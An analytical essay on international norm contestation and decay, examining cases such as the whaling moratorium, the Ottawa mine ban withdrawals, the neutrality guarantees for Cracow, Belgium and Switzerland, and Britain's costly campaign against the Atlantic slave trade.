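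Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that the effect of a challenge to a norm depends on whether it disputes the norm's application or its validity. Disputes over application are about whether the norm covers a particular case and what it requires there, while disputes over validity are about whether it should bind anyone at all. If North says its agents entered the embassy because the ambassador was building a bomb, it is disputing how immunity applies. It would be disputing the norm's validity if it said that immunity is outdated and protects spies.

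Other states can answer the first claim by denying that there was a bomb, or by pointing out that the convention makes no exception for one. Either way, they still have a standard for judging North, and the argument may make it more precise. If the second claim succeeds, governments no longer think embassies ought to be off limits, so they have no grounds for condemning a burglary, and a state considering another one expects less trouble.

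Most disputes over the responsibility to protect, which UN members adopted in 2005, have been about how to apply it. It makes each state responsible for protecting its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and makes the international community responsible for acting if the state fails. In 2008 the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked it when Myanmar's junta refused foreign help after a cyclone. Other governments disagreed, and the argument established that the norm covers natural disasters only if the government itself is responsible for massive harm to its people. The UN Security Council authorized force in Libya in 2011 but could not agree on a resolution about Syria. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann see no decay in these disputes, because hardly anyone denied the responsibility itself.

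That is a fair reading of what governments said, but it is little comfort to Syrians. Everyone can accept a norm as valid while disputes over how to apply it prevent anyone from acting on it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann acknowledge that governments have applied the norm inconsistently, and add that contestation that never stops can also erode a norm.

The ban on commercial whaling shows how a dispute over applying a norm can become a dispute over the norm itself. The International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium in 1982, and by the end of the decade commercial whaling had ceased. At first, governments and indigenous groups argued about exemptions. The Makah, from the northwestern United States, applied for a quota although they had not hunted whales for seventy years, and Japan insisted that its catch was scientific. In the 1990s, whaling states began to attack the ban itself. Its supporters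 had presented it as a temporary measure while the number of whales was uncertain, and scientists had since found that some populations were not endangered. Several Caribbean and African governments with little interest in whaling joined them, partly because they resented Western countries deciding what others could eat.

Still, catches stayed small. Norway and Iceland together took 516 minke whales commercially in 2012. So the ban had weakened much more in what states said about it than in what they did. Whaling no longer mattered much to any of these economies, so material interest does not easily explain the revolt. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame the lack of any body that could settle disputes over the rules, along with aggressive anti-whaling campaigns and American threats of sanctions, which turned whaling into a matter of national principle.

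They warned that the ban might decay further without such a body. In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, so some whales were safer after Japan openly rejected the norm than when it claimed to comply.

### Fair procedure and the power of challengers

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to six cases. Four are the prohibition of torture, the responsibility to protect, the whaling moratorium and the duty to prosecute, which states institutionalized in the International Criminal Court. The other two are historical: the transatlantic slave trade and privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. The researchers collected and hand-coded data on each dispute to compare how the norm was contested with how robust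 it remained.

They find that a norm is likely to weaken when challengers contest the validity of its core claims, but remains robust when the dispute is about how to apply it and does not become permanent. In the four contemporary cases, whether a dispute moved from application to validity depended on whether states thought international institutions had treated them fairly. In the historical cases, the relative power of the challengers mattered.

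Whaling illustrates the point about fairness. The International Whaling Commission's own scientific committee proposed allowing some catches again, but states opposed to whaling blocked or delayed the proposals. Changing the rules requires a three-quarters majority, so whaling states could lose every vote while believing that the evidence supported them.

All four contemporary norms are tied to standing institutions whose procedures states can resent. Governments in the age of privateering had few such institutions, so unfair procedure could hardly have explained much then. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of the period from the effect of having an institution, so they do not show that power used to matter and fairness matters now. Fairness here also means fairness to the states that a norm binds, and the people it protects may have no part in the procedure. If powerful states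 stopped needing the institutions they share with others, the historical cases would probably be the better guide.

### The conditions for norm death

In a 2012 article, Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn studied norms that seem to have disappeared and traced their decline to open breaches that went unpunished. Each unpunished breach encourages the next, until states stop regarding the new practice as a breach. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann object that the article's case studies never examine that last step, although it marks the difference between a norm that many states break and one that no longer exists.

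In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) ask why some successful challenges abolish a norm while others only limit it. Challengers succeed only if they are stronger than the norm's defenders. The result then depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its context is. A precise norm dies when the context changes, because states cannot reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in a stable context survives, but the challengers reinterpret it to cover less.

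Suppose North and South promise to "respect Middle's independence" and to keep all troops at least ten kilometres from its border. A new missile then makes that strip militarily vital to North. North can keep the first promise in name while demanding a say over Middle's defence policy, but no reading of "ten kilometres" lets it station troops at five, so it has to obey the second promise or repudiate it.

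This qualifies the case for clear rules. If the strongest party is determined to get its way, the weak may lose a precise rule outright but keep a reduced version of a vague one. Whether the vague rule is better for them depends on how much protection the reduced version still gives.

Percy and Sandholtz reject the idea of norm death almost entirely. They count a norm as dead only if it has ceased to exist in any form, and they think this happens only when the area of life it regulated disappears. Otherwise, states modify norms, replace them or let them become obsolete. They argue that norms survive because each is connected to others. The rule against torture, for example, belongs to a larger body of rules about human dignity and the treatment of prisoners, and those rules can revive it after it has weakened. They recommend studying norms over long periods, because norms that seem to be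 declining sometimes reappear in a changed form.

### Four disputed deaths

The two camps disagree about four norms in particular.

**Mercenaries.** Since the nineteenth century a norm has barred people who fight for profit from taking part in combat. Governments nonetheless began hiring private military companies in large numbers in the 1990s and 2000s. Petersohn (2014), in *Reframing the Anti-mercenary norm*, argues that the companies at first resembled mercenaries, since the old definition covered anyone paid to fight, in attack or defence. Their advocates then worked to exclude defensive shooting from what counted as combat, so that an armed guard who fired on insurgents in defence would not be a mercenary. *A Rational-constructivist Explanation for the Evolution and Decline of the Norm* goes further and describes leaders adopting a new norm that made mercenaries legitimate again. The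 treaty definition was already so narrow that, as the historian Geoffrey Best remarked in a line repeated by Völkerrechtsblog, a fighter could easily avoid meeting it.

**Unrestricted submarine warfare.** A protocol of 1936 forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were safe, unless it resisted or refused to stop. To comply, a submarine generally had to surface, where it was most vulnerable. Germany accepted the protocol, but a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the Second World War. Theatrum Belli's *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl* recounts that the American Pacific fleet received orders for unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The tribunal at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol but did not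 base his sentence on that violation, partly because the United States had fought the same way. The protocol is still in force, and the wider principle that civilians are not targets has grown stronger on paper, even though the case appears to fit Panke and Petersohn's account of how norms die, with a precise rule, a drastic change in circumstances and powerful challengers on both sides. CIMSEC's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* treats the duty to rescue survivors as a current but underdeveloped legal question.

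The narrow American definition of torture in 2002 led some scholars to conclude that the norm against torture was dying. In *How Norms Die: Torture and Assassination in American Security Policy* (2014), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that such norms get their strength from professional groups, such as military lawyers, who are somewhat insulated from politics and expect to act consistently over many years. Democracies are good at creating these norms because they respond to public campaigns, but that responsiveness also makes them bad at keeping the norms, since a frightened public and leaders who invoke its safety can override the professionals. Kutz also thinks a norm can lie dormant and recover. President Obama prohibited cruel treatment of detainees almost as soon as he took office in 2009.

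**Declarations of war.** The Hague Convention of 1907 required states to give explicit warning before starting hostilities. Formal declarations became rare after 1945, and the United States made its last in 1942. Fazal, who in 2012 listed this norm among those dying, attributes the change to the growth of the laws of war, because a declaration would openly commit a state to obeying them. A defender of Percy and Sandholtz's view can point to the later duty under the UN Charter to report any use of force in self-defence to the Security Council, which serves some of the same purpose. Russia did not declare war on Ukraine in February 2022, but it sent the council a letter claiming self-defence.

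The measures of robustness give different verdicts on these norms.

| Norm | Legal standing | Conduct | Reaction to breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mercenaries | Treaties in force, with a narrow definition | Many governments hire armed contractors | Weak if the firm is said to be guarding something |
| No sinking of merchant ships without warning | Protocol still in force | Major naval powers broke it in the Second World War, with few tests since | Recorded at Nuremberg but not punished |
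| No torture | Ban in force without exceptions | Many states still torture, mostly in secret | Wide condemnation, few prosecutions |
| Declaration before war | Convention still in force | States almost never comply | Practically none for the missing declaration |

All four norms survive in law. Judged by how people react to violations, the norm against torture has most clearly survived, because governments still hide torture and others still condemn it. The norm of declaring war has most clearly been lost, since hardly anyone complains when a state goes to war without a declaration.

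### What death means to a victim

Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. Panke and Petersohn ask whether a particular rule has been abolished, while Percy and Sandholtz ask whether anything is left of it or has taken its place. They could agree about every ship sunk in the Pacific and still disagree about whether the norm died there. Percy and Sandholtz's definition also makes death almost impossible, since a norm may lose all its effect and still count as replaced. Some factual questions remain, such as whether a new rule restrains states as much as the old one did and whether governments privately still feel bound.

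Percy and Sandholtz's advice to take the long view is sound for a historian of norms, but the people whom a norm protects need it to work at a particular time. A sailor on a torpedoed merchant ship gains nothing if the principle that submarines ignored survives. A prisoner gains nothing from the survival of the ban on torture if officials have defined his treatment as something less. A US Senate committee found that the CIA had used its harsh methods on at least 39 detainees, and Obama's order came years too late for them.

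*How Constitutional Norms Break Down*, an article about unwritten rules of American government, argues that under certain conditions subtle revision of a norm is more worrying than outright defiance. Officials who revise a norm claim to be following it, which gives its defenders less to protest against than an open breach would. This is a reason to doubt that disputes over application, such as the one over the definition of torture, are as harmless as Deitelhoff and Zimmermann suggest.

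Still, a norm that survives in law can bring some remedy later. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Poland to compensate two men whom the CIA had held at a secret site there. The court could do this only because the prohibition had remained binding. Such remedies depend on a living victim, a court that can hear the case, and a state willing to pay. A group that had permanently lost its power would need others to revive the norm on its behalf.

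### Leaving the mine ban

The recent withdrawals from the treaty against anti-personnel mines are a current test of these theories. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. The ban also seems to have restrained governments outside the treaty. The United States never joined, but *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) notes that before the recent reversals the country had stopped producing new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and supplied none until it gave some to Ukraine in 2024.

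In March 2025 Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced that they intended to leave the convention banning anti-personnel landmines. Ukrinform's *Poland, Baltic States pulling from anti-personnel landmines convention* reports that their defence ministers said security in the region had "fundamentally deteriorated" since the four countries ratified the treaty. Finland followed in April. All five states gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August, which started a six-month waiting period. Their withdrawals, the first in the treaty's history, took effect in December 2025 for the Baltic states, on 10 January 2026 for Finland and on 20 February for Poland.

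The new mines are meant for use. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, linked them to a project to secure the borders with Belarus and the Russian enclave of Kaliningrad (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*). *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (The National, 2026), citing the annual survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines and that Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028. Poland finished destroying its old stockpile only in 2016.

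The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?") examines why Finland changed its mind about anti-personnel mines. It puts most weight on new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine, but also mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States and Finland's demographic and economic conditions. Whether those assessments justify mines is disputed. In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, the Polish politician Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska says Ukraine used almost three million mines early in the invasion and significantly delayed the Russians. But in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób*, Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International says nobody presented data during the withdrawal process to show that the mines had stopped Russian troops.

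For Poland and Finland, which both joined in 2012, the ban had seemed to require little. Their earlier compliance resembles that of an orchestra playing easy music, a comparison used by Downs and his colleagues. Once their governments came to think they needed the weapon, they stayed in the treaty for only a few more years. No internalized belief was strong enough to outweigh the fear of invasion, though the five withdrawing states did follow the treaty's withdrawal procedure and did not lay mines in secret while still members.

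Panke and Petersohn's account fits the way the five states broke with the ban. The treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances" and permits no reservations, so a government that wanted mines on its border could not reinterpret the rule to allow them. But the five states were not stronger than the treaty's other members and did not need to be, because no one could stop them from leaving. The ban ended only for those five, and 162 states remain bound by it.

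Ukraine, which cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. It has been producing and using anti-personnel mines, some of which it drops from drones. Its position is closer to a dispute over application, since it claims that the rules do not apply during its war but has not renounced them permanently. The other members rejected this claim in Geneva that December and affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. They expressed only "regret" over the five lawful withdrawals, wording that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought too weak.

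The norm is in fair condition among the treaty's members, judging by whether other states still call a breach a breach. It looks weaker outside the treaty. On the second day of the Geneva meeting, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the limits on where American forces could use mines. His memo shows how little the stigma now restrains a powerful state that never formally accepted the ban. Lesch and Zimmermann list stigma among several rival explanations of why norms gain and lose strength, alongside power, contestation, precedent and legal institutions. They call for research that combines these explanations and identifies the conditions for turning points, so current theory cannot be used to predict how many more departures the ban could survive.

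The case differs importantly from Middle's because the Polish and Finnish governments would be putting their own civilians at risk. Civilians made up at least 84 percent of the 6,929 people whom mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured in 2025. The governments say they are doing it to protect those civilians from invasion. They therefore have a reason to map and fence their minefields that a strong party would lack if only outsiders were in danger.

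Not every state with a similar interest made the same choice. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, and Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict. Norway's decision is modest evidence that the norm can still influence a government that feels threatened. But its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is more than 1,300, so Norway may have less use for mines.

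## Great-power guarantees after the balance changed: Switzerland, Cracow and Belgium

Middle depends on a promise by its neighbours. Its closest historical counterparts are three small polities that the great powers of nineteenth-century Europe declared neutral by treaty, mainly to stop one another from controlling them. Cracow lasted 31 years as a free city, Belgium's neutrality lasted 75 years, and Switzerland's neutrality continues today.

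### Cracow: the guarantors reach an agreement

Austria, Russia and Prussia had partitioned Poland, and in 1815 all three wanted Cracow, its former capital, for its trade and position on the transport routes. *The Free City of Kraków in the Regional Security Policies* (Cichoń, 2019) describes the city's free status as a compromise that gave Cracow to none of them, and says that the three powers' leaders assumed from the start that it would be temporary.

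Article VI of the *Final Act of the Congress of Vienna/General Treaty*, as translated in "The World and Japan" Database, declares Cracow "for ever a free, independent, and strictly neutral city" under the protection of Austria, Prussia and Russia. Article IX forbids the three powers to send in armed force "upon any pretence whatever". In return, the city had to hand over fugitives from their territories.

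The powers' interest in the compromise weakened after the Polish uprising of 1830–31. Defeated insurgents took refuge in Cracow, and the three monarchies came to fear revolution more than one another's gains. In 1833 they agreed that any conspiracy in the city would count as a breach of its neutrality and entitle them to occupy it. In 1835 they secretly agreed that one of them should absorb it.

Another eleven years passed before the annexation. Pásztorová (2019), in *Austria's annexation of Cracow in 1846*, finds that the powers wanted Cracow to ask to be absorbed and looked for ways to prevent opposition from the other states that had signed the Vienna treaty. They planned to close the city's markets until it asked to join Austria's customs area, and to stop it from founding a bank or opening diplomatic relations. The treaty therefore still had some influence, but it affected how the powers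 took the city more than whether they took it.

In February 1846 Polish insurgents proclaimed a national government in Cracow, and by early March Austrian and Russian troops had occupied the city. The tsar threatened to annex it himself if Austria did not. Prussia held back, mainly because its merchants shipped goods through Cracow free of duty. Its foreign minister, Canitz, also worried that people would ask whether states kept treaties only when it was expedient. But Prussia gave in because Russia pressed hard and it feared isolation. That autumn Britain and France quarrelled over the marriages of the Spanish queen and her sister, which made a joint protest unlikely, and Austria annexed Cracow in November.

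The guarantee of Cracow fails the persistence test, under which a norm must still restrain a party that could break it and would gain by doing so. The three powers were no longer determined to deny Cracow to one another, they could take it whenever they liked, and Austria eventually annexed it. Their remaining rivalry even hastened the annexation, since the Austrian chancellor, Metternich, argued that Russia would otherwise have taken the city.

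The case also counts against Panke and Petersohn's claim that challengers cannot reinterpret a precise rule. A ban on armed force "upon any pretence" could hardly be more precise, but the powers evaded it by treating Cracow's neutrality as a duty the city had failed to perform, rather than as a protection. Canitz told the British that the republic had committed suicide. This argument can be used against a weak party whose protection depends on its good conduct, especially when its protectors judge that conduct.

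Britain had signed the Vienna treaty but was not one of Cracow's protectors. The foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, argued in a protest recorded in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, that the general treaty repeated the main articles on Cracow word for word, so three signatories could not cancel them without the others. He had already warned the German powers, in a speech quoted by The Spectator, that if the treaty was "not good on the Vistula" it might be equally bad on the Rhine and the Po, where they had territory to lose. In March 1847 the radical politician Joseph Hume proposed that Britain stop the payments it owed Russia under the settlement. Britain kept paying, even while fighting Russia in the Crimea a few years later.

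Small German states accepted Austria's reasons for annexing Cracow but feared that a larger neighbour might annex them next, and Austria and Prussia had to work to reassure them. In Italy, according to Šedivý, the annexation encouraged people to want a united national state that could protect them in a world ruled by force. Observers thus saw the breach as a reason to rely less on treaties, though their reactions did not help Cracow.

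### Belgium: a breach and a response

The Congress of Vienna joined the Belgian provinces to the Netherlands in 1815. Oakes and Mowat (1918), in a British treaty collection published during the First World War, explain that the larger state was supposed to be strong enough to keep its neighbours' armies out of a region where they had often fought. When the Belgians broke away in 1830, the powers turned to neutrality instead. In the treaty of 1839, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed Belgium as an "Independent and perpetually Neutral State". Britain had a particular interest in keeping other great powers off the coast facing its own. The Belgians had not asked for neutrality, and their king told Queen Victoria in 1856 that it had been forced on them.

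In 1870, when France and Prussia went to war, Britain signed a treaty with each of them, promising to help defend Belgium if the other invaded. Neither country invaded. The guarantee worked while a strong state was prepared to fight for it, but we can't tell whether France or Prussia would have respected Belgian neutrality without that threat.

By 1914 Germany's interest had reversed. Prussia had gained from a rule that kept French armies out of Belgium, but Germany now expected to fight France and Russia together, and its generals planned to defeat France quickly by marching through Belgium. On 2 August Germany demanded passage and offered to guarantee Belgium's independence and possessions after the war. Belgium refused, and German troops crossed the border on 4 August. The same day the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, told the German parliament that the invasion broke international law and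 that Germany would try to right the wrong once it had achieved its military goals.

The norm failed to restrain Germany. It did affect what Germany said, since Bethmann Hollweg did not dispute that Belgian neutrality was valid or that it applied. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would count his admission in the norm's favour, but German troops occupied most of Belgium for four years.

Germany later changed its argument. In October 1914 a German newspaper published captured records of talks in 1906 between the head of the Belgian general staff and the British military attaché. Germany's defenders took them as proof that Belgium had already abandoned its neutrality. The three powers had made much the same charge against Cracow. Oakes and Mowat reply that the talks concerned only how Britain might help if Germany attacked. Oakes had worked for the British Foreign Office, so their account is not impartial,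 but the chancellor's speech supports it, because he called Belgium's protest rightful.

Britain declared war on 4 August in the name of the treaty, though its ministers had other reasons to fight. Two days earlier German troops had entered Luxembourg, whose neutrality Britain and other powers had guaranteed in 1867, but Britain did not go to war over that. The 1867 guarantee was collective, which Britain took to mean that it need not act alone, although Oakes and Mowat think the moral obligation was the same. Luxembourg also mattered less to Britain strategically because it has no coast. The different responses suggest that Britain would not fight over a broken guarantee unless it also had a strategic interest or the guarantee's wording was more binding.

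The British cabinet had discussed Belgium on 29 July and decided that its response would depend more on policy than on legal obligation. On 2 August it promised to protect the French coast from the German fleet. Several ministers still opposed going to war for France, but the invasion of Belgium persuaded most of them to support it. Two who had offered to resign changed their minds, and only two left the government. The norm therefore probably helped Britain enter the war sooner and more united, though historians disagree about whether it would otherwise have stayed out.

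The expected British response had also restrained France. In 1912 the French commander, Joffre, wanted to be free to advance through Belgium, but his government refused because it feared losing British support. This restraint was an indirect effect of the norm if British ministers and voters would have turned against France because they thought an invasion wrong, but an effect of British interests if they cared only about who held the Belgian coast.

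Britain's conduct does not meet the persistence test in either case, because its interest in Belgium was as strong in 1914 as in 1839. Britain had its own reasons to fight, and the guarantee gave it a cause that its public could unite behind. Belgium recovered its independence because Britain's side won.

### Switzerland: three explanations for one outcome

The Swiss had tried to stay neutral since the Italian wars of the early sixteenth century, according to an older book on Project Runeberg, so the powers recognized an existing policy in 1815. A neutral Switzerland separated France from Austria and kept both from controlling the Alpine passes. King's Collections' *Swiss neutrality* notes that the coalition against Napoleon agreed to this neutrality at Vienna and then suspended it, partly to let its own armies enter the country. Austria, France, Britain, Prussia and Russia formally guaranteed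 it in November 1815, after Napoleon's defeat.

The balance that Switzerland served lasted in some form until June 1940. Germany had replaced Austria as France's main rival, but France and Germany each still wanted to deny Switzerland to the other. When France fell, Germany and its ally Italy controlled or dominated almost all the land around Switzerland. The German army drew up invasion plans, but Hitler never ordered it to carry them out.

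One explanation is that the Swiss would have been hard to defeat. They had mobilized about 430,000 soldiers in 1939, and after France fell they prepared to give up the lowlands and fight on in the Alps. There is good evidence that similar military considerations mattered before the First World War. Alfred von Schlieffen, who designed an early version of the German plan to attack France, considered a route through Switzerland but rejected it because his troops would have had to beat a capable army and then break through French forts in the Jura mountains. Belgium was flatter and led to the open side of the French defences. In 1914 Germany was bound by Prussia's promises to respect both countries' neutrality, but it broke only the promise to Belgium, whose territory its plan required it to cross.

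Switzerland was also useful to both sides. In the Second World War, German coal for Italy travelled through Swiss rail tunnels, and the Swiss central bank bought more than a billion francs' worth of gold from Germany, which needed Swiss currency to pay for imports. The Allies also sold Switzerland gold, and relied on it to look after their prisoners and diplomatic interests in enemy countries. Switzerland's usefulness is hard to separate from its defence, since the Swiss had mined the tunnels and could have destroyed much of what Germany wanted from them.

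The third possibility, that the powers accepted Swiss neutrality as right, is a poor explanation of Germany's restraint in 1940, because Germany invaded five other neutral countries that spring. The norm may have helped indirectly, because a country that both sides recognized as neutral could act as banker and go-between for both. But that protection would have lasted only as long as the services were worth more than the territory. Hitler was also busy with Britain and then the Soviet Union, so Switzerland may have survived partly because Germany lost the war.

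The Swiss case therefore doesn't show that a norm outlived the power and interests that created it. By the Second World War the original balance had gone and Germany could probably have conquered Switzerland, but it is doubtful that Germany would have gained by doing so while the war lasted. Since 1945 Switzerland's neighbours have had even less reason to invade, so the guarantee they comply with is now close to obsolete.

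### The neutrality vote of 2026

Neutrality also limits what Switzerland itself may do, and those limits are now in dispute. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Swiss government adopted most of the European Union's sanctions against Russia. Opponents, led by the former minister Christoph Blocher of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, responded with a popular initiative to define neutrality in the constitution as "perpetual and armed". According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* (2026), the proposal would have barred Switzerland from imposing sanctions on states at war unless the United Nations had imposed them, and from cooperating with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be.

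On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters rejected an initiative to enshrine stricter neutrality rules. News' *Swiss voters overwhelmingly reject initiative to enshrine stricter neutrality rules* (2026) gives the official result as 70.15 percent against, on a turnout of 47 percent, with majorities against in all 26 cantons. Ticino came closest to accepting it, with just under 52 percent against.

Both camps in the vote on tightening constitutional neutrality said they supported neutrality, so the dispute was over how to apply the norm. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the result was "not a vote against neutrality". He said it left the government free to decide on sanctions case by case. Switzerland has also worked with NATO for 30 years without joining.

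The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin* quotes Blocher's claim that Switzerland has had no war for 200 years because it is armed and neutral. We can't tell from two centuries of peace how much each contributed. Blocher is more persuasive when he says Russia now regards Switzerland as a party to the conflict, because neutrality protects a country only if the states at war believe in it. Moscow had urged voters to back the initiative. For now, Russia's view matters little to Swiss security, because Russia is far away and Switzerland's neighbours are friendly.

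The Federal Council describes neutrality as a means to security, independence and prosperity, and Swiss voters seem content to let the Council adapt the policy to those ends. So Switzerland's long neutrality is not evidence of a state keeping a norm against its own interests.

### Limits of the comparison

The three cases suggest that guarantees are a weak means of prevention. In no case did a promise alone clearly hold back a great power that could break it and expected to gain. In two of them, a guarantor itself broke a protection that had been declared permanent. The treaties had more effect on how the powers justified themselves and how others reacted, but this helped the victim only in Belgium, where a guarantor had its own reason to fight.

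Switzerland, Cracow and Belgium are too few cases to show whether norms outlive the power and interests that created them. They also differ in terrain, wealth, military strength and how easily potential rescuers could reach them, and any of these differences might explain the outcomes. Cracow was far inland and surrounded by its three protectors, so Britain could not have defended it even if it had cared as much about Cracow as about Belgium. Switzerland is the only case of survival, and at least two factors other than the norm could each fully explain it.

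A fairer test would compare small states that were equally weak and tempting, some with guarantees and some without. It would also need guarantors who had come to believe in their promises. Cracow's protectors expected from the beginning to end its independence, so their conduct is weak evidence about norms that people believe in.

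## A norm kept at a cost: Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a better test, because many of the people behind it plainly believed in the norm and keeping it was expensive. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They define a costly moral action as one that a state justifies on moral grounds and that, on balance, harms its own citizens' wealth, safety or lives. The Africans on the slave ships had no votes in Britain and no army that could threaten it, so neither fear of them nor a bargain with them explains why Britain acted.

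### From leading trader to enforcer

Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported across the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar. Parliament nonetheless banned the slave trade to recently captured colonies in 1806 and abolished the rest of it in 1807. In 1833 it voted to free the slaves in Britain's colonies, who then had to work as "apprentices" until 1838.

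The ban of 1807 did not apply to foreign ships. Britain could search them while it was at war with most of the slave-trading nations, but in 1817 a British court ruled in the case of the French ship *Le Louis* that it had no such right in peacetime. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) describes how Britain then negotiated with one state at a time for the right to search its ships. Courts with a judge from each country decided whether to condemn the ships Britain captured. Slavers evaded the treaties by changing flags or forging papers, and the historian Christopher Lloyd estimated that the patrols stopped only about a tenth of the traffic. Traders still shipped an average of 525,000 slaves a decade between 1811 and 1850.

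Britain responded to these failures by increasing its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty after 1844. Parliament also authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845, whether or not those governments agreed. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there, and by September Brazil had passed a new law against the trade. The United States, whose flag had sheltered many slavers, accepted mutual searches in 1862. Cuba banned further imports in 1867.

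### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign against the slave trade, mostly from disease, and that it cost Britain roughly 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years. The campaign also caused a war scare with the United States in 1841 and a long quarrel with France over searches of ships.

By 1850 British colonies grew only 15 percent of the world's sugar, down from 55 percent just before abolition. In the first 35 years after abolition, output in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 percent while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share would therefore have fallen by about half even if its output had stayed level. But its rivals could expand partly because they still imported slaves, which British planters could no longer do.

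The estimate of 1.8 percent covers much more than the navy.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income, yearly average | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal effort | 0.05 | Spending on suppression |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 | Spending on emancipation |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 | Revenue forgone |
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 | Trade forgone |
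| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 | Trade forgone |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 | Trade forgone |
| Carrying sugar | 0.23 | Trade forgone |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24 | Loss to consumers |
| Sum of the rows | 1.95 | |
| Total as published | 1.78 | |

The rows add up to 1.95 percent, but the published total is 1.78. The difference of 0.17 equals the row for exports to West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape don't explain the discrepancy. They may have left that row out of the total because some of those exports were supplies for slave traders, which another row already includes.

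About three-quarters of either total is business that British merchants, shippers and manufacturers lost. The article does not show how each row was calculated, so we can't tell whether the losses are net of what the same ships and capital earned in other trades. If they aren't, the real loss was smaller. The table also mixes the effects of banning the trade with those of freeing the slaves.

Directly suppressing the trade cost only 0.05 percent of national income. The historian Alan Lester criticizes campaigners for a naval memorial who attributed the whole cost, which they rounded to 2 percent, to the squadron off West Africa. Adding compensation and lost customs revenue brings the cost to the Treasury to 0.22 percent, about the same share of income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. But the £20 million in compensation was a shock when Parliament approved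 it. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) puts it at about 5 percent of GDP at the time.

The relevant figure depends on what a government was tempted to do. Returning Britain to the slave trade might have recovered some of the lost business. Just recalling the patrols would have saved a small fraction of that, along with some sailors' lives.

### Was the slave economy already in decline?

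The historian Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), argued that Britain had sacrificed little. According to his "decline thesis", slavery in the sugar islands was already failing, and abolition and emancipation served British capitalism. If he was right, Britain gave up the trade once it no longer needed it, much as realists would expect.

Seymour Drescher challenged Williams in *Econocide* (1977), whose title refers to the economic damage that abolition did, as did David Eltis in *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (1987). Kaufmann and Pape draw on both books and regard the decline thesis as discredited. World sugar production reached a new high in 1805, Britain's shares of sugar and the slave trade were both rising, and the West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 percent in 1803–07. The British West Indies declined after the ban,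 so their decline can't explain why Parliament passed it.

In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, James Walvin says that an economic explanation derived from Williams has become a general consensus this century, though he gives more weight to a shift in public feeling. Nicholas Radburn, also in History Today, describes the Atlantic slave system of 1787 as enormous, thriving and profitable.

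Political interests are harder to dismiss. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, points out that the victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had removed the threat of invasion, and that Parliament expected the United States to end its slave imports and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit. This helps explain why abolition passed when it did. But defenders of the trade also appealed to national security, arguing that commerce with the West Indies supplied the experienced seamen the navy needed in wartime (Petley 2015).

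Once Britain had banned its own trade, it also had a reason to stop its competitors from importing slaves. Kaufmann and Pape reply that by the late 1830s few Britons except the West Indian planters would have gained much from this, and the planters had lost their political influence. Everyone else would have paid more for tropical goods.

### Reform at home and the "saintly logroll"

Most Britons thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but no significant movement for action formed until the 1780s. That movement drew its core support from Protestant Dissenters, such as Baptists, Quakers and Methodists, whom the law barred from universities and various offices. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church of England as parts of one corrupt system. The church owned two slave plantations in Barbados, and colonial governments persecuted Dissenting missionaries.

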